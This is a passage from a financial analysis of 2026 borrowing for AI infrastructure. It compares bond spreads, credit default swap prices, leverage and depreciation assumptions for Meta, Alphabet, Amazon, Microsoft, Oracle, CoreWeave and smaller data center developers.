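Ehsan gives several likely reasons. Alphabet has higher credit ratings (Aa2 from Moody's and AA+ from S&P) than Meta (Aa3 and AA-). On 30 October S&P also changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, which means it sees a greater chance of a downgrade. It cited uncertainty about Meta's capital spending and free cash flow. Finally, Meta was new to euro investors, and first-time borrowers sometimes pay a little more.

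Ehsan also cites Meta's negative free cash flow as a reason, but it explains less than it seems to, because Alphabet had a larger shortfall in the third quarter ($9.1 billion, compared with Meta's $2.1 billion). However, a fine and chip inventory accounted for most of Alphabet's shortfall.

Meta's falling profits probably mattered more. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, but its costs rose 68%. Operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Some of that fall may be temporary, because Meta set aside money for a legal penalty in New Mexico. But Meta also has to recover most of its AI spending through advertising, while Alphabet has a large cloud business whose customers pay it directly for computing power.

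In late October, Meta sold about $37.5 billion of stock and announced plans to sell up to $60 billion more over time. This should have reassured lenders, because shareholders take losses before bondholders do, which makes the bonds safer. Moody's kept its outlook on Meta stable and expects the company to keep holding more cash than debt.

### Strong orders at higher prices

Orders for AI-related bonds didn't fall steadily during 2026. They were weakest in July and then recovered.

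| Date (2026) | Sale | Amount sold | Orders as a multiple of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Alphabet, 100-year sterling tranche | £1 billion | nearly 10 |
| March | Amazon, dollars | about $38 billion | 3.3 |
| April | Meta, dollars | $25 billion | 3.8 |
| July | Amazon, dollars | $25 billion | 2.5 at the peak, 1.6 at the end |
| July | Holding company for Meta's El Paso campus | $12.55 billion | 1.6 |
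| August | Alphabet, dollars | $25 billion | 4.6 |
| September | Amazon, sterling | £4.25 billion | 2.5 at the end |
| November | Alphabet, euros | €6 billion | 2.8 |
| November | Meta, dollars | $15 billion | 3.9 |
| November | Meta, euros | €9 billion | 5.9 |

Most of these figures are based on peak orders. Demand for the 100-year bond is a poor guide to demand for a whole sale, because the bond was a small tranche aimed at a few kinds of investor.

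Relative to its size, Meta's November dollar sale drew about as many orders as the average sale by large US technology companies in 2026, 金融界 reports. Orders are a poor measure of how safe investors think Meta is, because they depend on the price. Meta's euro sale drew twice as many orders relative to its size as Alphabet's, even though investors considered Meta the riskier borrower. Meta's banks first offered spreads of about 140 basis points on the shortest notes and 370 on the longest, which made the bonds attractive, then cut both by 37 basis points.

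The dollar sale followed the same pattern, with a starting spread of about 250 basis points on the 30-year bonds and a final spread of 220. Investors were still willing to lend Meta large sums, but they charged much more than in April.

New-issue concessions show part of the same change. Just before Meta's October 2025 sale, its existing 2054 bonds traded at a spread of 94 basis points, according to PitchBook. The new 30-year bonds were priced at a spread of 98, a concession of four basis points. Alphabet's concession in August 2026 was probably about 15. In a calm market, investment-grade companies outside AI often give only a few basis points, or none.

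A small concession can understate the increase in borrowing costs, because traders often mark down a company's existing bonds when they hear of a coming sale. The spread on Meta's 2054 bonds rose ten basis points that same day in October. The new bonds paid about 14 basis points more than the previous day's spread.

### Higher spreads for AI borrowers, calm elsewhere

Gundlach, who runs the investment firm DoubleLine Capital, compared AI companies with other borrowers in a September webcast. 董 reports his figures in *新债王Gundlach警示：若美联储按兵不动，长端利率将大幅攀升*. Spreads on investment-grade AI bonds had risen from about 50 basis points to about 125, while other investment-grade spreads had hardly moved. Spreads on high-yield AI bonds had risen from about 180 basis points to about 325, while other high-yield spreads were near their lowest of the year.

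Gundlach preferred emerging-market bonds to US corporate debt, so his view of the market supports his investment advice. The increase he cited is much larger than the 13 to 16 basis points that Wood found for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta between early June and October. Gundlach's group probably includes weaker companies, and he may have measured from an earlier date.

John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, described the same split as "a tale of two markets" in Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. He had seen bonds from companies rated AA or A trade at spreads normal for BBB or even BB, which is a junk rating.

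The average investment-grade spread was still in the high 70s of basis points at the end of November. AI bonds make up a small part of the index, so their spreads can change a lot without moving the average much. Nine technology companies, a rough stand-in for Gundlach's group, account for just over 6% of the index. If their spreads rose by 75 basis points and all other spreads stayed the same, the average would rise by less than five basis points.

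Meta's spread of 220 basis points isn't directly comparable with that average, which includes many shorter bonds. Investors normally want a bigger spread on a 30-year bond than on a five-year one. The change in Meta's own 30-year spread is better evidence that its lenders had become more demanding.

### Why spreads can widen without fear of default

Funds' limits on lending to any one company can push up spreads by themselves. Suppose a $10 billion fund can lend no more than 2% of its money to any one borrower. Once it owns $200 million of Meta's bonds, it can't buy more, even if it is certain that Meta will repay. Meta then has to offer a higher yield to attract buyers who were less interested at the old price.

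Meta's three dollar bond sales and the euro sale raised about $80 billion, and its partners' holding companies for Hyperion and El Paso sold about $40 billion more in bonds. The guarantees give fund managers good reason to count the holding companies' bonds as Meta debt, and a manager who does so may reach the fund's limit on Meta debt without buying many bonds from Meta itself.

Funds that copy a bond index must buy more of a company's debt as its share of the index grows, but most other managers choose their own bonds and are judged against the index. Those nine technology companies' share rose by about half in a year, so managers who wanted to keep the same position relative to the index had to increase their holdings of the companies' debt by about half, often by selling something else. Managers who don't want that much exposure to one industry need a lower price to accept it.

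Investors who expect more bond sales also have a reason to wait. Bloomberg's analysts expect the hyperscalers and smaller AI cloud companies to invest nearly $4.5 trillion over three years, according to 金融界. Queen told Chief Investment Officer that companies expecting returns of 30% to 50% from AI may not care about another 50 or 100 basis points of spread. Queen concluded that even if the bonds are attractive now, "they’re going to be a better deal down the road".

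Investors who buy too early can lose money even if Meta makes every payment on time. If an investor buys a 30-year bond at a yield of 7.5% and the next sale offers 8.0%, the first bond loses nearly 6% of its value, equal to about nine months of interest.

Investors can place only limited reliance on companies' statements about their financing plans. In October, Meta's finance chief told analysts that the company had no specific financing plans to announce, Rijo reports. Within three weeks, it had sold about $37.5 billion of shares and $25 billion of bonds. Amazon had also kept borrowing after its statement in July.

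### Too many bonds, or real doubts about repayment?

Meta paid higher spreads than Alphabet, although it sold about $50 billion of bonds in 2026 and Alphabet sold roughly $90 billion. Alphabet's total is larger even when the El Paso bonds are added to Meta's. The supply of each company's bonds therefore doesn't fully explain the difference in spreads.

The euro sale is even harder to explain by supply. Meta had never sold euro bonds, so funds that buy only euro debt can't have reached their limits on Meta, while Alphabet had already sold €9 billion in May. Meta's premium may exist partly because it was new to the market or because funds limit their holdings of technology companies as a group, but a gap of about 40% in spreads strongly suggests that investors considered Meta a weaker borrower.

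The supply of new bonds explains the increase in spreads across the strongest AI companies better than credit quality does. Ally Betancourt, a credit strategist at J.P. Morgan Private Bank, argued that concerns about these companies' credit quality may be overblown, since many have little debt relative to their size and rising earnings. That argument was stronger in September, before Meta reported a 37% fall in operating profit.

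Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, disagreed with the supply explanation. He pointed out that the price of credit default swaps (insurance against default) had risen for the hyperscalers but not for banks, which sell more bonds than any other industry. This is evidence, though not proof, that investors were worried about the hyperscalers' credit, because investors who own a lot of a company's debt may also buy this insurance to reduce their exposure.

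The gap between short and long spreads suggests that any such worry is about the distant future. Meta's euro notes due in 2031 pay 103 basis points over the benchmark, while those due in 2065 pay 333. If investors thought Meta might fail within a few years, they would demand a large spread on the short notes too. But doubts about AI profits in the 2040s and an expected increase in new long-term bonds would each raise long spreads most, so the gap can't be used to tell them apart.

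A long pause in bond sales would be more informative. If spreads fell while the companies' profits and spending plans stayed the same, supply was probably the main cause. If spreads stayed high even as funds regained room to buy, investors were probably worried about repayment. A rise in spreads after a bad earnings report, when no new bonds were expected, would also suggest worry about repayment, as would a downgrade of Meta below AA-.

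## Oracle and CoreWeave: borrowing against contracts with a few customers

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can repay their lenders with money from the large businesses they already run. Oracle and CoreWeave depend much more on future payments from a few AI companies. Those companies have signed contracts for computing power that Oracle and CoreWeave often still have to build or buy. Lenders charge both far more than they charge the other three.

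### Oracle's record bond sale

Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds at the start of February 2026, according to Business Recorder's *Alphabet sells bonds worth $20 billion to fund AI spending* (2026). Investors placed about $129 billion of orders, which was a record and slightly more than Amazon received for a much larger sale in March.

The bonds were part of a plan to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the year. Oracle said it would raise about half of that by selling common shares and securities that convert into shares. Selling these would make the bonds safer, as with Meta's share sale later in the year.

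In the fiscal year that ended on 31 May 2026, Oracle's free cash flow was about minus $24 billion. Its total debt is $125.3 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026). In July, Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026) reported that Amazon was the only non-financial company with more debt in the Bloomberg index of US corporate bonds.

### One notch above junk

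On 9 July S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, the lowest investment grade. S&P cited rising capital spending, an uncertain path to profit, fast-changing competition and heavy reliance on a few customers, according to Caixin's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026).

S&P had also raised its forecast for Oracle's capex in the fiscal year to May 2027 from $60 billion to between $90 billion and $95 billion, and its forecast for the company's cash shortfall from $24 billion to $42 billion, according to TMTPost's *标普下调甲骨文评级至BBB-，距离垃圾级仅一步之遥*. Capex may exceed even the higher forecast. Oracle spent $28.5 billion in the first quarter of that year, and at that rate it would spend $114 billion over the full year. Its free cash flow for the quarter was minus $5.4 billion, so the shortfall was running below S&P's forecast.

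S&P's analysts conceded that Oracle's finances were not investment grade at the time. They kept the rating because they expected the AI contracts to bring in cash in their third to fifth years, and said they were "still giving the company time to prove their business case". Kevin Koharki, an accounting professor at Purdue University, quotes these remarks in a critical commentary, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026).

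Koharki's main objection is that S&P forecasts Oracle's debt to rise 412% between fiscal 2022 and 2028 but its interest costs to rise only 271%. For that to happen, the average rate Oracle pays would have to fall by more than a quarter, which is implausible for a borrower whose credit is getting worse. Part of the gap may be innocent, because accounting rules let a company add interest on a building under construction to the building's cost instead of reporting it as an expense, and debt taken on late in a year bears only a few months of interest that year.

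His point about timing is harder to answer. S&P said the rating could come under pressure if Oracle's free cash flow is not positive in fiscal 2028. Oracle's managers expect it to turn positive only in the second half of that year, CFi.CN reports. The second half would have to make up for any shortfall in the first, so a delay of a few months in opening data centers could leave free cash flow negative for the year.

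A cut to junk would affect many investors, because Oracle has $117 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg index. Funds that can hold only investment-grade debt would have to sell, and buyers in the much smaller junk market would have to absorb the bonds. The Bloomberg index uses the middle rating of the three big agencies, so one more cut by S&P alone might not remove Oracle from it.

Oracle's bonds already yield about as much as junk bonds. Its bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters story. The average junk bond yielded 8.41% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Meta's new five-year bonds carried a coupon of 5.85% in November. At those rates, borrowing $10 billion for five years would cost Oracle about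 $262 million a year more than it would cost Meta.

### How much of Oracle's backlog depends on OpenAI

Oracle's backlog is the money customers have agreed to pay for services it hasn't yet delivered. It was $638 billion in the summer, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Кредитный риск Oracle вырос до максимума почти 18 лет*. That is about five times Oracle's debt, so it looks like ample cover for lenders.

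But Stanciuc reports that about half of that revenue depends on a single customer. That customer, ChatGPT developer OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to buy roughly $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI can pay that much only if it grows rapidly or finds new investors. Oracle's bondholders therefore bear much of the risk of lending to OpenAI but receive only their fixed interest if OpenAI succeeds.

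Oracle must also pay for chips, buildings and power before it can profit from its backlog, and it has committed to $288 billion of data center leases that haven't started. If OpenAI paid for only half of what it ordered, Oracle would lose about $160 billion of expected revenue, a quarter of its backlog, but would still owe the full rent on its leases.

How much of that loss Oracle could recover would depend on why OpenAI cut back. If OpenAI had lost customers to rivals such as Anthropic or Google, those rivals would need more computing power, and Oracle could rent them the empty data centers. If customers were spending less on AI in general, Oracle would be looking for new tenants while its competitors also had empty data centers to fill.

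Investors already treat news about OpenAI as news about Oracle. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt rose to a record the same day.

### What the price of default insurance implies

Investors insure debt with a credit default swap (CDS). The buyer pays the seller a yearly fee, usually for five years, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. On 4 December, the fee for Oracle's debt was 384.87 basis points of the amount insured, so insuring $10 million cost about $385,000 a year. If Oracle defaulted and its bonds fell to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller would pay the buyer $6 million.

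The price can be converted into a rough chance of default. Suppose a CDS costs 300 basis points and lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption for unsecured bonds. On $100 of debt, the seller collects $3 a year and loses $60 if the borrower defaults. The seller breaks even if the yearly chance of default is 5%, because 5% of $60 is $3. In general:

yearly chance of default ≈ CDS price ÷ (1 − recovery rate)

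For Oracle, dividing 3.85% by 0.60 gives an implied default probability of about 6.4% a year, or about 28% over five years. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed recovery. The same price would imply 4.8% a year if lenders recovered only 20%, and 9.6% if they recovered 60%.

All these figures probably overstate how likely Oracle is to default. The calculation assumes that sellers charge only enough to cover their expected losses, but they also charge for taking risk. An Oracle default would probably come during a wider slump in AI, when sellers were losing money elsewhere too. Banks and funds that have lent heavily to AI companies also buy Oracle swaps to protect themselves against a general downturn, and their demand raises the price. Historically, well under 1% of companies rated BBB- have defaulted within a year. Ratings can lag behind events, so Oracle's true risk may lie between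 that rate and the one implied by swap prices.

Changes in the price are more useful than its level, though new demand for insurance can also move the price. Oracle's CDS was above 200 basis points when Koharki wrote in mid-September, a level last seen in the 2008 financial crisis. It had reached 356 by 25 November, according to Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026), and it rose almost 30 basis points more in the next nine days.

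### How CoreWeave makes money from borrowed chips

CoreWeave is the best-known neocloud, a company that runs data centers mainly to rent out computing power for AI. It borrows money, buys chips, mostly from Nvidia, and installs them in data centers that it often leases from others. Its customers include Meta and OpenAI. CoreWeave uses their payments to cover its running costs and repay its lenders, and keeps what is left. It had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026).

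A simplified example shows how sensitive this business is to interest rates. Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips and rents them out for five years at $400 million a year. Power, staff and building rent cost $110 million a year, which leaves $290 million a year to pay lenders. The company repays the loan in five equal yearly payments.

| Interest rate | Yearly payment to lenders | Left for the company each year |
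|---|---|---|
| 9.75% | $262 million | $28 million |
| 15% | $298 million | –$8 million |

The customer pays in full in both cases, but at 15% interest the project loses money. Income from the chips after the fifth year would help, though by then they would be competing with much newer ones. CoreWeave can usually borrow more cheaply by giving lenders a claim on its chips and contracts, so it wouldn't pay 15% on all its debt. But unlike Alphabet or Amazon, a company with such thin margins can't ignore a rise in rates.

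### The October sell-off

CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds in April with a 9.75% coupon. On 14 October they traded at 81 cents on the dollar and yielded more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). A buyer at that price would pay $810 for a $1,000 bond and receive $97.50 a year in interest, about 12% of the purchase price. The rest of the yield would come from the $190 gain when CoreWeave repaid the bond in full.

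CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% the same day. Its CDS spread had already risen from 547 basis points at the end of June to 881 on 12 October. Assuming a 40% recovery rate, that spread implies an almost 15% chance of default each year, subject to the same cautions as Oracle's figure.

The bonds fell further on 15 October, to about 75 cents on the dollar, and the CDS stood at 1,100 to 1,200 basis points, according to *CoreWeave 2031 bonds yield past 16 percent* (Mark, 2026). Those figures are less certain because they come from an investment blog. EconoTimes, citing Reuters, reported yields of about 15% for the week.

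No single event clearly set off the selling. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that a high inflation figure on 14 October briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%. Investors often sell corporate bonds when Treasury yields jump, but CoreWeave's bonds had already fallen the day before, and its CDS had been rising since the summer. Craig Manchuck, a bond manager at Osterweis Capital Management, told MarketWatch that investors feared the company had borrowed too much too fast and might run out of ways to raise more.

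Many AI borrowers have to repay their debt within a few years, often by taking out new loans. David Royal, the investment chief at Thrivent, said such companies "can't refinance it at 15%". Lenders who doubt that others will refinance a company demand higher yields themselves, which can make refinancing even harder.

CoreWeave replied that its backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations". Michael Intrator, its chief executive, told staff that investors sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company and act irrationally. Investors had changed their minds quickly. *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10% the previous November. CoreWeave's own bonds collapsed four months after the June loan.

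The selling spread, but lenders were avoiding particular weak companies more than junk bonds in general. The CDS prices of Meta and Oracle rose markedly in October, 智通财经 reported. Chip makers' shares fell for a sixth day in a row on 14 October. The average spread on bonds rated CCC, the riskiest junk bonds, had widened from 9.04 percentage points in early May to 12.67 on 13 October, while the average for all junk bonds was only 3.16 points. CoreWeave's rating is in the B range, above CCC, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, said its bonds were trading more like CCC debt.

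### What CleanSpark had to offer lenders

Smaller developers were paying more to borrow even before October. In July, CleanSpark, a data center developer best known for mining bitcoin, signed a 20-year lease with Meta for a site in Sandersville, Georgia. CleanSpark (2026) described the tenant as a "high-investment grade global technology company". In September, a CleanSpark subsidiary sold $2.276 billion of secured notes, which give lenders a claim on particular assets if the borrower doesn't pay.

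CleanSpark's five-year notes yielded 8.25% and sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar, according to Eastmoney's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). Before fees, the company therefore received about $34 million less than it must repay. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* described the terms as "big concessions".

CleanSpark paid more to borrow than Cipher Digital did in a similar deal in June. Cipher sold $810 million of junk bonds at 6.25% for a Texas data center that Amazon had leased for 15 years, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*. CleanSpark's yield was two percentage points higher, which costs it about $46 million more a year on its larger sum. Higher Treasury yields may explain part of the difference, as may the size of CleanSpark's deal, which was almost three times as large.

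At that price, the notes attracted about $10 billion of orders, more than four times the amount on offer. As with Meta's bonds in November, investors were willing to lend plenty for AI projects but wanted a much higher return. 智通财经 reported that by late October some US data center developers were paying up to 7.2% on investment-grade bonds and up to 10% on junk bonds.

Meta's strong credit didn't make CleanSpark's notes investment grade. A tenant normally starts paying rent only once the building is ready, so lenders to a developer bear the risk of delays and cost overruns. The notes also come due after five years, while the lease runs for 20, so CleanSpark will probably have to refinance much of the debt in 2031 at whatever rate lenders then charge.

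Lenders have begun to ask for terms that reduce these risks. Brill writes that they want borrowers to repay more of the principal early and to provide more collateral. They also want leases that are harder for tenants to escape, and prefer finished data centers to ones under construction. Early repayment matters especially for loans backed by chips, which lose value quickly. If a borrower has repaid 60% of a loan after three years, the chips need to be worth only 40% of the original loan to cover the rest.

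### Strong contracts, shared customers

The case for lending to these companies starts with their contracts. CleanSpark had a 20-year lease before it borrowed, whereas a developer that builds an office block on speculation may never find a tenant. Many of CoreWeave's customers must pay for the computing power they have reserved whether or not they use it. Some of the tenants are among the most profitable companies in the world. Secured lenders can also seize the chips or buildings if the borrower fails.

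These protections have limits. A contract is worth only what the customer can pay, so a promise from OpenAI is much weaker than one from Meta or Amazon. Customers may also be able to cancel if a data center opens late. Collateral helps most when a single borrower fails because of its own problems, such as bad management, since another company can take over the equipment. But if demand for AI computing fell, many lenders would be trying to sell similar chips and buildings at once.

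Many of the borrowers also depend on the same few customers. The yields in the table are from different dates, and those for Oracle and CoreWeave are on bonds already trading.

| Borrower | Main or named customers | Yield | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher Digital | Amazon | 6.25% | June |
| Applied Digital | CoreWeave | 7% | June |
| CleanSpark | Meta | 8.25% | September |
| CoreWeave | Meta, OpenAI and others | over 15% | 14 October |
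| Oracle | OpenAI, about half the backlog | 8.47% | 4 December |

If OpenAI couldn't pay its bills, Oracle and CoreWeave would lose revenue. CoreWeave might then struggle to pay rent to Applied Digital, whose bondholders have never lent to OpenAI or CoreWeave. Oracle's landlords and their lenders would face the same problem. It would be less dangerous if Meta decided to rent less computing power, because Meta could still honor its existing contracts. But CoreWeave would have trouble replacing that business when those contracts ended.

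Fund managers' usual limits on lending to any one company don't account for this risk. A fund that lends 1% of its money to each of Oracle, CoreWeave and Applied Digital stays within a 2% per-borrower limit, yet 3% of its money depends at least partly on OpenAI.

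## Whether the companies can repay: what the borrowers share and where they differ

The five hyperscalers buy similar chips, rent computing power to many of the same customers, and pay for data centers long before those customers pay them. They differ much more in how easily they could repay their debt. Microsoft's debt equals about four months of operating profit, while Oracle's equals almost five years.

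| Billions of dollars | Microsoft | Alphabet | Meta | Amazon | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, early December 2026 | about 65 | about 138 | about 109 | 186 | about 135 |
| Operating profit, latest quarter | 45.9 | 40.6 | 22.9 | 28.1 | about 7 |
| Debt as a multiple of yearly operating profit | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| Interest cover at recent borrowing rates | over 50 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 2.4 |
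| Capex, latest quarter | 45.2 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 77.3 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow, past 12 months | 85 together with Meta | 19.7 | 85 together with Microsoft | –42.4 | –23.7 |
| S&P rating | AAA | AA+ | AA- | AA | BBB- |

The debt figures add each company's recent bond sales to its last known balance and leave out leases. Microsoft owed about $40 billion before its October sale. Yearly profit is the latest quarter's profit multiplied by four. Oracle's profit is an estimate. It earned $1.56 a share in the quarter to August, or roughly $4.7 billion, after interest and tax that probably took another $2.3 billion. Its free cash flow is for the fiscal year to May. The combined figure for Meta and Microsoft is Fitzgerald's $62 billion for four companies minus the amounts for Alphabet and Amazon. The ratings for Microsoft and Amazon date from late 2025.

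Interest cover is operating profit divided by yearly interest. The table uses the interest each company would owe if it refinanced all its debt at a recent five-year rate, such as 4.80% for Amazon and 8.47% for Oracle. Microsoft's figure uses Alphabet's rate. This is a harsh test because many older bonds have lower coupons and won't mature for years. Oracle would still earn more than twice its interest bill, but it would have little left for new data centers.

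Meta's profit figure here excludes a $9.89 billion charge for settling lawsuits by US state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without that charge, operating profit would have risen 11% instead of falling 37%, so the reported fall is weak evidence that Meta has become less able to repay. However, its margin narrowed even without the charge. Adding the roughly $40 billion of bonds for Hyperion and El Paso would raise Meta's debt to 1.6 times its yearly profit, close to Amazon's ratio.

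A company can also repay debt by investing less. Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion of cash in the year to September, and Amazon's brought in $168 billion. If both stopped all capital spending, Alphabet could repay its debt in about nine months and Amazon in 13. Oracle, with $32 billion of operating cash flow in its last fiscal year, would need more than four years. But none of them could stop spending that quickly, because they have already signed leases and contracts for chips and power.

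Oracle has some protection that these ratios don't reflect. Its customers have prepaid for or supplied $75 billion of the hardware in its large AI contracts, which reduces how much Oracle has to borrow. Customers who supply their own chips also bear the loss if the chips become outdated. Prepayments probably explain much of the jump in Oracle's operating cash flow to $23 billion in the quarter to August, about three times its operating profit, but Oracle still owes those customers the computing power they paid for.

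### How Microsoft went so long without selling bonds

Microsoft went nine years without a US bond sale mainly because it is so profitable. It kept half of its $92.3 billion revenue as operating profit in the September quarter, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Its capex of $45.2 billion was slightly less than that profit. Alphabet's capex was 1.3 times its operating profit, Meta's 1.5 times, Amazon's nearly three times and Oracle's about four times.

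Microsoft had expected to spend more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). It returned $10.2 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, while Alphabet bought back no shares. *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (The Irish Times, 2026) described a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders.

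Microsoft also uses other companies' buildings and chips. It gets the use of data centers without paying the full price at the start through finance leases, which are long leases that accounting rules treat much like buying in installments. Its capex figure normally includes these leases. Microsoft also rents computing power from neoclouds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay one of them, Nebius, at least $17.4 billion over about five years.

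Neoclouds and landlords often borrow to build what Microsoft rents, so some of the debt behind Microsoft's expansion is on their balance sheets. Microsoft therefore depends on lenders more than its low debt suggests. It is still by far the safest borrower of the five, and its $25 billion debt sale in October equaled about seven weeks of operating profit.

### Debt has grown about as fast as earnings

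Lenders often compare a company's debt with its EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as patents). EBITDA is roughly what the business earns before paying lenders and taxes or replacing equipment. Alphabet's operating profit of $40.6 billion plus $8.4 billion of depreciation gives an EBITDA of about $49 billion for the quarter, or $196 billion a year. Its debt is 0.7 times that annual figure. The other four companies' debt is also a smaller multiple of EBITDA than of operating profit, because they all have depreciation to add back.

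According to Brill, the hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, and their yearly EBITDA by $323 billion. That is about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly EBITDA, which lenders would normally consider modest.

But the companies have already spent those extra earnings. Yearly capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by well over $450 billion in the same two years. The group's free cash flow is forecast to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027, and Brill expects it to be positive again by 2029.

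The forecast for 2027 looks reasonable. Analysts expect capex of $330 billion at Amazon and $300 billion at Alphabet. If the companies spend that much and their operating cash flow keeps growing at its recent pace, 29% a year at Amazon and 13% at Alphabet, free cash flow would be about minus $100 billion at Amazon and minus $90 billion at Alphabet. Microsoft's surplus would have to cover any shortfalls at Oracle and Meta to keep the combined shortfall near $200 billion.

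The recovery by 2029 is less certain. Brill uses a projection that EBITDA will grow 30% a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow, a related measure, had been growing 23% a year. At that rate, EBITDA in 2029 would be about 15% lower than in Brill's projection, and the companies would need to borrow for longer or cut their spending.

Invesco may hold these companies' bonds, so it could gain if other investors shared Brill's confidence. But Invesco is keeping cash in reserve because it expects the bonds to get cheaper, and Brill warns that the companies may build more than customers need.

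In July, Moody's similarly said that the hyperscalers' balance sheets were among the strongest of any companies and that their investment-grade ratings faced no imminent risk, according to Ma. It also said that the companies' move from software to expensive physical assets required unprecedented investment. Moody's also has a conflict of interest, because borrowers pay for their ratings. S&P, which had just cut Oracle's rating, was more cautious and warned that investors were "growing leery of quickly rising leverage".

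### Why EBITDA flatters a company whose chips wear out

EBITDA excludes depreciation. This is harmless for a company whose main assets are software and brands, but a company that rents out AI chips has to keep replacing them, so its depreciation is a running cost that it paid in advance.

Depreciation is also rising quickly, because it lags behind spending. Alphabet's third-quarter depreciation was 49% higher than a year earlier, as Rijo reports, but its capex was still six times its depreciation. If 65% of that capex went to servers that last six years and the rest to buildings and equipment that last 20, one quarter's purchases would eventually add about $1.6 billion to every later quarter's depreciation. A full year at that pace would add $6.5 billion a quarter to the current $8.4 billion. Alphabet's EBITDA wouldn't reflect the increase, because EBITDA excludes depreciation.

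Each company's managers estimate how long its servers will be useful. In January 2025, Amazon cut the life it assumes for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That same month, Meta raised the life it assumes for most of its servers to five and a half years. Assuming a longer life raises reported profits in the early years but doesn't change how long the servers are useful.

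Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers and pays for them with a 30-year bond at 6.375%, the rate Alphabet paid in August. The servers bring in $3 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

| Billions of dollars a year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Depreciation | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Interest | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Profit before tax | 0.70 | –0.97 |

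Debt is 3.3 times EBITDA in both cases, yet one project makes a profit and the other loses money.

The difference matters even more for repaying the bond. Over six years, the servers bring in $18 billion. After $3.8 billion of interest, the company has $14.2 billion, enough to repay the $10 billion principal and keep $4.2 billion. If the servers last only three years, they bring in $9 billion, or $7.1 billion after interest. The company is then $2.9 billion short of the principal, with worthless servers and 27 years left on the bond.

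Most companies would spend that income on new servers to keep their customers rather than set it aside for 30 years. The bond pays for only the first generation of servers, and over its life this company would need five generations if each lasted six years, or ten if each lasted three.

A long bond does protect the company from having to refinance in a bad year, as CleanSpark may have to in 2031. A five-year installment loan would match the servers' useful life better and repay lenders while the chips still had value, but the payments would take most of the company's income during those years.

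### How much revenue a year of AI spending needs

GlobalCapital estimated the five companies' 2026 capex at $775 billion. Some of that goes to things like Amazon's satellites and warehouse robots, so we assume $700 billion goes to AI. The table shows the estimated extra revenue the AI equipment must bring in each year to break even.

| Assumption | Billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 65% goes to servers and networking gear that last six years | 76 of depreciation |
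| 35% goes to buildings and power equipment that last 20 years | 12 of depreciation |
| The whole $700 billion costs 5.5% interest | 39 of interest |
| Total depreciation and interest | 127 |
| Running costs take 40% of revenue | 211 of revenue needed |

The companies pay for much of this from their own cash, so their actual interest bill is lower. But shareholders expect a return on that cash, usually more than 5.5%, so $211 billion would cover costs without earning shareholders a worthwhile profit. The amount the companies need depends most on how long the servers last. If the servers lasted three years, the companies would need about $337 billion a year. If the servers lasted six years and running costs took only 30% of revenue, they would need $181 billion.

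Cloud sales are the easiest revenue to compare with this, because customers pay directly for computing power.

| | Latest quarterly revenue | Growth over a year | Added quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13.0 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | $10.8 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $15.6 billion |
| Oracle cloud | $11.6 billion | 62% | $4.4 billion |
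| Total | $121.5 billion | 56% | $43.8 billion |

The Google figures come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and the Oracle figures from Oracle (2026).

Together, the four cloud businesses added revenue at a rate of about $175 billion a year. Much of that came from equipment the companies bought in 2025, when they spent about $448 billion. On the same assumptions, the companies needed about $122 billion of new revenue to cover that spending, so cloud growth has been more than enough.

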